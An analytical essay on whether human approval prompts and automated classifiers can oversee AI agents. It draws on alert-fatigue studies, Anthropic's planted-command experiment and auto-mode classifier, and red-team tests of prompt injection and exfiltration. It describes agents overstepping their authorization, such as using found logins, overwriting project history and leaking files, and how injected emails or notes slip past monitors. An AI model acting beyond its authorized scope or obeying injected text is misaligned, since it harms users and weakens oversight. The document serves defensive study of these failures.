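*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. One is overload, in which a person has too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. The other is desensitization, in which people respond to an alert at first and then gradually stop. The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years, covering about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

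The evidence favored overload. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. After adjusting for other factors, Ancker and colleagues estimated that each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

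The total number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and people did not consistently tire of new reminders. Of the six reminders introduced during the study with enough data to follow, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to an alert about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

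The finding about repetition seems the most useful for AI assistants. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, and for drug alerts they overrode 99.9% of repeats. An employee who has approved one email to her manager may likewise treat the next request as already decided. If an attacker's email prompted that request, she could approve it because of her earlier, reasonable decision.

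Timing may also affect whether people notice a dangerous request. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff typically described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. An assistant's approval requests also nearly always arrive when the user wants something else.

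The clinical figures don't measure how often people make mistakes. Clinicians often know things about a patient that the software doesn't, and many overrides are correct. Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether individual decisions were correct. They also didn't assign anyone to receive more reminders, so some unmeasured difference between clinicians could explain part of the result.

### One clearly dangerous command

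A researcher must know which request is dangerous to measure mistakes directly. Anthropic arranged this for Claude Code, its programming agent, which works largely by running commands on the user's computer. A command might test a program, delete a folder or upload a file.

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

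The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, and it blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

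| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a command runs only if both the person and the automated reviewer allow it. Together they would block 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone blocks 89.0%, so adding the person raises the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

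A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the reviewer were perhaps less obviously dangerous, and so harder for people to catch too.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with an automated reviewer, which is doubtful. They might rely on it and pay less attention, as the research on complacency would predict. But if the reviewer handled the routine requests and left people only a few, they might read those more carefully.

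People also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the company chose when to show the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it late may have been hastier from the start.

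Fatigue can explain only part of the failure. Testers who saw the command early still approved it about 83% of the time, so a product that kept everyone as alert as they were at the start of a session would raise *b* only to about 0.17. If these testers are typical, Turan's simulation greatly overestimated early accuracy, because its reviewer judged the first few requests perfectly.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

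The testers may not be typical, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. Earlier laboratory research suggests this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment with a browser warning at a bank's website, in which 53% of all participants clicked through but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. Programmers working on their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%.

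Other features of the experiment could have made people look better than they are. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make it look routine. We can't say how these effects balance out, but even if people refused clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

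Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in an announcement that the automated reviewer would become the default on several paid plans, and reported there that business users who adopted the reviewer ship about 25% more code changes. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands or report how often the testers and the automated reviewer blocked harmless ones in the experiment. The rate of blocked harmless commands matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, which would make it useless.

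These doubts weaken the 89% figure more than the 13.6% figure. Anthropic could have chosen commands that its own classifier handles well, perhaps unintentionally, but professional testers should also have found it easy to spot a clearly dangerous command. An independent replication would still be valuable, preferably with people working on their own projects.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. That is consistent with the experiment if people concentrate more when more is at stake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their oversight varied with risk and the importance of the task, but also with trust and time pressure, and urgent work on an important system may involve a lot of both.

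### Approving 97% of requests

In an August 2026 article, Anthropic reported that people accepted 97% of requests in ordinary use. It had reported 93% earlier that year. The two figures may cover different users or kinds of request, so they don't show that people became less careful.

Even a 97% approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer with no other objections would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Real users refuse more often than either, presumably because they also turn down safe commands that aren't what they wanted. Distinguishing careful reviewers from careless ones requires a test like the planted command.

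Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which is plausible because a plan describes the whole task and gives the user something to judge. But people can reject a plan without being alert to danger, simply because they prefer a different approach. A plan also usually comes before most of the work, so it won't mention a hostile web page that the agent reads an hour later.

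Many users have also arranged to receive fewer requests. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all approvals, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow practically any program.

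These habits reduce *f*. As a rough illustration, suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and people catch 13.6% of them whenever approvals are on. If approvals are off in a quarter of sessions, people stop about 10% of all dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%). The "don't ask again" choices and broad rules would reduce this further.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions for harm, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. So people do approve harmful actions in their own work. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between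 the users who chose each one.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference, so developers should be careful about treating approvals as a sign of what users want. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on approvals from tired people may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next person's review worse. They have not measured whether this happens.

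### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how approval fails outside experiments. Its title refers to "YOLO mode", programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking. The paper collects 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to harm.

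Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even a careful reader could not determine from the request.

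Zhong and colleagues argue that too many uninformative requests drive people to approve everything automatically. Some users face hundreds of requests in a session, so it is understandable if they turn the requests off.

These counts of reports can't show how often people miss dangerous commands, because people rarely complain publicly about a command they noticed and refused. The collection also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, since injected instructions played a part in only 21 cases and most of the harm came from agents making mistakes.

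Where the reports made it clear whether the user noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, but 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss. When users never found out, the harm was typically the theft of login details. An employee will soon miss files that her assistant deletes, but she may not notice if it sends copies to a stranger, because she still has the originals.

### Everyday tasks and people who don't program

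Independent research on ordinary users has produced less discouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

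One group approved or refused each action. Another group had a model review the actions automatically. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as deleting something.

The standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people every time and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Yan reports that participants set 140 rules and that 148 overreach actions went ahead under them. Each person set four rules and faced seven overreach actions, so there must have been 35 people and 245 overreach actions, of which the rules blocked about 40%. People who decided on every action must then have blocked about 60%, and the automated reviewer about 54%. With groups of this size, that gap is too small to show that people did better than the reviewer.

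Still, 60% is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Part of the difference is probably due to how often problem requests appeared. Yan's participants saw an overreach action about every two or three requests, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 others. Yan's participants had also practiced on examples from each category and reviewed only 18 actions. An office employee would have few of these advantages and might approve harmless requests for months before a hostile one arrived.

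Participants set 114 of the 140 standing rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. Unexpectedly, a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under these rules. People who had written their own rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

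In Yan's study, the agent overreached with no attacker involved. *Are You Sure?* (2026) is closer to the case of a hostile email because it studies how people respond when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. Participants carry out realistic tasks on a platform built for the study, without knowing that the experiment concerns security. This avoids a common flaw in such studies, since people who expect an attack tend to look for one.

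*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews recent work and reports that people rarely notice this kind of deception. It also cites research on agents that operate a screen for the user. Overseeing these agents helped people avoid manipulative websites, but it added to their mental load and narrowed their attention. So supervision can help while leaving people less able to notice something outside the part of the screen they are watching.

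### From a command to an email

Nobody has yet published a test like Anthropic's for office email on a similar scale. That gap matters more now because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would also make automated review the default in most of its Claude apps. The evidence it gave still came only from Claude Code.

Office workers might do better than the testers when a request shows an unfamiliar recipient, since they don't need technical knowledge to see that an email is about to go to a stranger. Yan's results, which came from people like them, give some reason for optimism.

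She would probably do worse with the false deadline, because nothing in the request would look wrong. Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command, and most approved it anyway.

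## Can approval requests be made worth reading?

An approval request can fail because the person doesn't read it carefully, which probably explains many of the approvals in Anthropic's experiment. It can also fail because careful reading wouldn't help, as with the false deadline. Most proposals for better requests address only one of these problems.

### When products ask now

Vendors mostly decide when an assistant must ask for approval by the type of action. Microsoft's Cowork, for instance, asks before it sends email or changes files. Google's list for Gemini in Chrome, which can browse and fill in forms for its user, is more detailed. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user may have to take over to finalize a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Gemini also "aims to ask" before it sends messages, changes the user's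 data, submits web forms, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data.

9to5Google reports that Chrome uses a fixed list to recognize sensitive sites, but that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. Ordinary software can check an address against a list regardless of what the model has just read. Hostile text can more easily disrupt a rule that depends on the model recognizing when to pause.

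The rule about sensitive sites is unusual because the agent asks for approval before it reads anything there. This can keep a manipulated agent away from a bank statement. But the rule covers only sites with private data, so it doesn't apply to an unfamiliar page that contains hostile instructions.

OpenAI promises that ChatGPT agent will ask for confirmation before "high-impact actions". Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, which uses a remote browser, they found no permission settings for the browser, and the agent opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although they had chosen "Needs approval" for that action. A draft does little harm, but a user who chooses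 that setting would expect to be asked.

Microsoft's developer tools offer more than a choice between yes and no. Wang and colleagues note that reviewers in its Agent Framework can attach comments or changes to an approval. Users of GitHub Copilot's command-line version can allow or refuse particular tools in advance. As the vendors describe them, none of these rules makes an agent ask for approval more often after it has read a stranger's text.

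### Asking less often

Turan's simulation is the clearest argument for fewer requests. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the product asks a person about every action that reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold means more requests. The chance that the person judges a request correctly is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request until the 65th, and from there on the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

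Suppose an assistant proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among the requests. The guard is fairly good, so the actions it rates as riskier include most of the dangerous ones. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the formula and the capacity of 25.

| Policy | Dangerous actions the person sees | Average reliability | Dangerous actions stopped |
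|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the 10 riskiest | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Ask about the 40 riskiest | 8 | 94% | 7.5 |
| Ask about all 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Asking about 40 actions works best. In the earlier formula, *f* falls from 1 to 0.8, but *b* rises from 0.56 to 0.94.

The benefit depends on how well the guard picks out dangerous actions. If it picked 40 actions at random, the person would see about 4 dangerous ones and stop 3.8, which is worse than asking about everything. The guard is likely to miss actions that result from injected instructions, because emailing a weekly summary to one's manager looks low-risk whether or not a stranger has altered the summary.

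In the simulation, the best threshold for asking reduced the share of dangerous actions that got through, but many still did. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, the best policy was to ask about 64% of actions, which let 56% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 69% when the product asked about everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to ask about 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39%.

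These results come from a simulation, not from trials with people. If people start out as unreliable as Anthropic's testers did, preventing fatigue can't help as much. Agreeing on which requests to drop is also hard. Turan had language models play three kinds of reviewer and label the simulation's 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 safe, while the "cautious" one labeled only 45 safe.

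In Yan's trial, a shorter list of requests did not by itself make people more careful. One group had an automated reviewer, which let 8 of the 18 actions run and passed the other 10 to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants saw the same overreach as the people who decided on every action, with three harmless requests around it instead of 11, but they stopped no more of it. This doesn't refute the simulation, because 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

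The timing of requests matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) placed checkpoints partway through a task to minimize the time people spend checking, correcting and repeating work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The method suits ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong hotel, because the agent can go back and repeat the step. Repeating a step can't undo a leak, so a schedule that minimizes lost time could easily put the check after the data has gone.

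Attackers can also flood people with requests or word them misleadingly, so a design that protects against honest mistakes may do worse against a deliberate attack.

### Showing what an action would complete

People seem to respond to consequences they can see. Among Yan's participants who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that they were traveling.

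It can be hard to tell from an approval request what an agent's action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example that begins with automatic reading. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing injected instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has no reason to object, because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

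The study proposes an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows the user's original restriction word for word next to the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it also shows a sentence saying that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that sentence. They come from a separate monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which sources, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

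Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the request, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
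| The same facts, organized by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In these results, *b* rose from 0.45 with the short description to about 0.76 with the ledger. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organizing them is less certain. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

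Better requests also took about twice as long to answer as the short ones. At these speeds, someone with 50 requests a day would spend nearly 28 minutes on them instead of 14, and might soon start skimming. The volunteers saw an unsafe action in half of their decisions, which probably kept them more alert than an office worker, who would see very few.

This proposal is the best suited to an attack that starts with a hostile document, but it needs a restriction to compare the action with. The user in the invoice example had stated one. The employee never told her assistant not to take deadlines from strangers, and she would probably not think to. The monitor would record that Friday's summary drew on the stranger's email, but it would also record every other email the summary used, and one entry is easy to miss in a list of sixty sources.

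The monitor can also miss violations. In a separate test it detected 107 of 120. For violations that only became visible across several steps, it detected 69 of 80 with complete records and 51 of 80 when some records were missing. If the monitor misses the connection between steps, the person sees a well-organized request that leaves out the important part.

### Predicting the person's answer

Software could answer the requests that a person would always answer the same way, leaving only the doubtful ones for the person. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this for access to personal data. They had 203 people in the United States train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no for that occasion only.

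A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers, their background and attitudes to privacy, and the choices of people with similar records. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its most confident predictions. Those covered only 25.9% of requests, so the person would still have to answer about three in four.

Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a program that allowed everything would have scored 69.3%. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the model scored 66.9%, though it did refuse some requests. Giving it the person's decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its score to 77.7%. The most important figure for security is that the full model granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

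The test counted only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of all answers applied to one occasion only, and those are probably harder to predict. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes the preferences in the same data as varying greatly between people and between contexts. The same person might share a location with one app but not with another.

Later work has made such predictions more consistent. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) describes a model for permissions that depend on one another. The model is designed to rule out predictions that a person would allow a narrow request after refusing the broader permission above it.

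A more basic problem is that these models predict what people would decide, and people often decide badly. When participants in Wu and colleagues' study wrongly thought a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that imitates them will tend to make the same mistake.

Prediction could help against an injected instruction that leads to an unusual request, such as sharing a passport number with a music app. It would help little if the request resembled those the user normally allows. The model bases its predictions on the user's task, the type of data and the tool requesting it, none of which would show that the request originated in a stranger's email.

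### Reviewing a plan or a batch

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but interviews in *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) suggest that plan review is less careful than this implies. Six of the ten software practitioners interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

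Felder and colleagues built a tool that lays out a plan's assumptions and lets the developer question or edit each part. Sixteen developers compared it with the planning modes in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They spent longer on review with the new tool, and more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. This suggests that people put more effort into reviewing a plan when they can easily change it.

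They also reported feeling more in control, but that is weak evidence that they were better protected. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, including the standing rules that blocked the least overreach.

Nobody tested whether the developers would notice a hostile instruction. An agent normally reads a project's files before it writes a plan, so text in those files could influence the plan. A tool that shows where each assumption came from could reveal this influence, but it can't cover material the agent reads after approval. Approval also doesn't ensure that the agent follows the plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which programming agents often departed from the plans they were told to follow.

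In batch review, a person checks a finished unit of the agent's work before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it lets people judge related actions together. The employee might look through ten drafted replies and notice that one is addressed to someone she doesn't know. The product would have to hold back every message until she had finished, and her review would not prevent data from leaking while the assistant was preparing the drafts. A batch can also grow too large. One of the interviewed practitioners, describing early work without a plan, recalled "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

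### Looking after the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues think redesigned requests are not enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who hands a task to an agent gets less practice at it and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. A reliable agent makes this worse, since the person rarely has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues extrapolate reasonably from decades of research on automation and early studies of generative AI, but they don't report an experiment on people who approve an assistant's requests, so their argument still needs testing.

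One of their proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. The employer could give a reviewer who misses several a break, other work or more training. Planted errors would also give a company an estimate of *b* for its own staff, which almost no employer has today. But if an employee refuses 10 out of 20 planted requests, her true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Narrowing that to about ten points either way would take roughly 100 planted requests.

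The planted errors must also be ones a person could detect. A strange recipient would be a fair test of attention, but a false deadline taken from an unread email would mostly test whether the employee happened to know the right date, and she might get the blame for a fault in the request. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews.

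They also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The employee could read her own email every other Friday, which would keep her familiar with her suppliers and their deadlines. On those days she would see the stranger's message for herself, but she would lose half the time the assistant was supposed to save.

Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve. A product might ask the user to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. This works well when she is choosing between two suppliers, but not when the agent is summarizing messages she hasn't read. The product could also ask "What assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. In the false-deadline case, this could prompt her to look up the contract. If the question appeared with every email, she would probably learn to click past it.

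Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections:

- People will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This fits an agent that acts better than one that summarizes, although search results at least show whose pages they are.
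- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or encourage too much trust, and that no interface can relieve the fatigue of long sessions. The invoice study supports both sides, since better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half and people still approved about a quarter of them.
- Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on people's ratings rewards fluent, confident answers. Prompt injection adds another difficulty, because a model that faithfully follows its user's instructions can still mistake a stranger's text for one of them.

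### Where the instruction came from

All of these measures depend on the assistant asking for approval, so they would not have helped the victim of an attack like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak, in which the assistant never asked. Planting errors in approval requests can't reveal this gap either, because it tests only the requests that users see.

An approval request also has to show whose instruction led to it. The designs tested so far show the action, its effects, the files behind it or the assumptions in a plan. For the Friday summary, the request should show that the contract deadline came from an email the employee hadn't opened, from someone she had never written to. She could act on that in seconds, even late in the afternoon. A product can easily record which emails entered the model's context, but it is much harder to establish which of them changed the answer, because the model processes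 them all as one stream of text.

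## Can an automated check stand in for the person?

If people let most of the dangerous requests through, vendors can have software judge requests instead. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired or hurry back to other work, and it can examine every action without interrupting anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer one for their programming agents.

A product can run an input check on an email, file or web page before the model reads it, and an action check on what the assistant is about to do. In the Friday case, an input check would examine the stranger's email when the search returned it. An action check would run only when the assistant tried to act, such as by emailing the summary to her manager. If the harm is a false deadline in the summary itself, only the input check has a chance of preventing it.

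### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has described in unusual detail, checks at both points. When Claude reads a file, fetches a web page or receives a result from another tool, a probe scans the text before it enters the context. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the assistant, it still reaches the model, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

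In auto mode, the assistant can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers can review and undo those edits. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, including commands, web requests and the use of outside tools. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest "allow" rules that users have written, so that the classifier can examine the commands those rules would have allowed.

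The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the assistant's actions, but removes the assistant's explanations and everything it has read. The assistant therefore can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed, and hostile instructions in outside text can't reach the classifier. If a file tells the assistant to send passwords to a web address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can tell that the assistant is about to send passwords to a site the user didn't mention, which is reason enough to block the action.

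Anthropic tested other designs. A classifier that also received the explanations and outside text missed more actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest, but it blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

The drawback of the chosen design is that the classifier can't identify where a detail came from. If the assistant cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier can't distinguish a number found in a search from one the assistant made up. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for resistance to injection. The drawback would be more serious for an email assistant. In the false-deadline case, the classifier would receive the employee's request to send her manager a summary and a matching email to her manager containing a summary. The evidence that something is wrong is in the emails the assistant read, which the classifier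 doesn't receive, so the probe would have to catch the attack.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason, and Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running without an interface.

### The results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained ordinary actions from its own employees' work. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized, such as by using a login it found. The third contained artificial attempts to send data out.

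| | 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 52 real overeager actions: missed | 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40, which makes the product much less annoying, but it also raises missed exfiltration attempts from 18 to 57. That tradeoff may be good for a programmer who can restore a deleted file, but it is less attractive for an assistant that handles confidential mail, because a leak can't be reversed.

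The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Sometimes it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to the new one. The clinicians who kept overriding repeated alerts seem to have made a related mistake, so an automated check can still reuse an old decision where a new one is needed, as a person can.

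### Harder tests of the action check

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks they designed to be difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Its auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions.

Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, the assistant often edited a file to get the same effect. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. In the earlier formula, *f* is therefore about 0.64 and *b* about 0.30, so auto mode stopped 19% of the dangerous actions.

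Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads were so different. That is fair, since they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. But ambiguity is normal in office work, where someone might ask an assistant to sort out their inbox without saying what it may delete.

It can also be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. The same routine command to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program might delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment. A reviewing model then receives a short report of what changed, and Caper keeps the result or undoes it.

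On 102 tasks where a project's own tools hid something destructive, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, using a classifier model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's own. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tools were harmless.

This is a strong argument for judging effects instead of wording, but it would be hard to apply to email. A sent message can't be taken back, which is also why Caper cuts off network access during its trial runs. Caper's reviewer also receives some of the output of earlier commands, with an instruction not to obey anything in it. This gives the reviewer more information, but also exposes it to hostile text that Anthropic's classifier never receives.

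### The tests from August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans, it published two tests by outside organizations. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

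On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those overall rates include attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

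Anthropic's fix mostly gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, which it can get without reading a stranger's text. An email assistant could similarly tell its reviewer whether the user had ever written to a recipient before. That would help the reviewer notice an unfamiliar address, but not a false deadline.

The other test covered indirect prompt injection from start to finish. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud. The comparison product was OpenAI's Codex, with and without its own automated reviewer.

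| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, with no approvals or reviewer | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access and no reviewer | 19.03% |

Zero successful attacks out of 720 with auto mode on is an excellent result, but it is weak evidence of auto mode's effect. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without it, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence that an automated reviewer can help, since the number of successful attacks was more than two-thirds lower with Auto-review.

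The ten repetitions also make the sample look larger than it is. No attack succeeded in the 72 separate scenarios, but attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that wasn't in the test, so nobody had adjusted them to get past auto mode. This doesn't obviously favor Claude over Codex, since attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on another.

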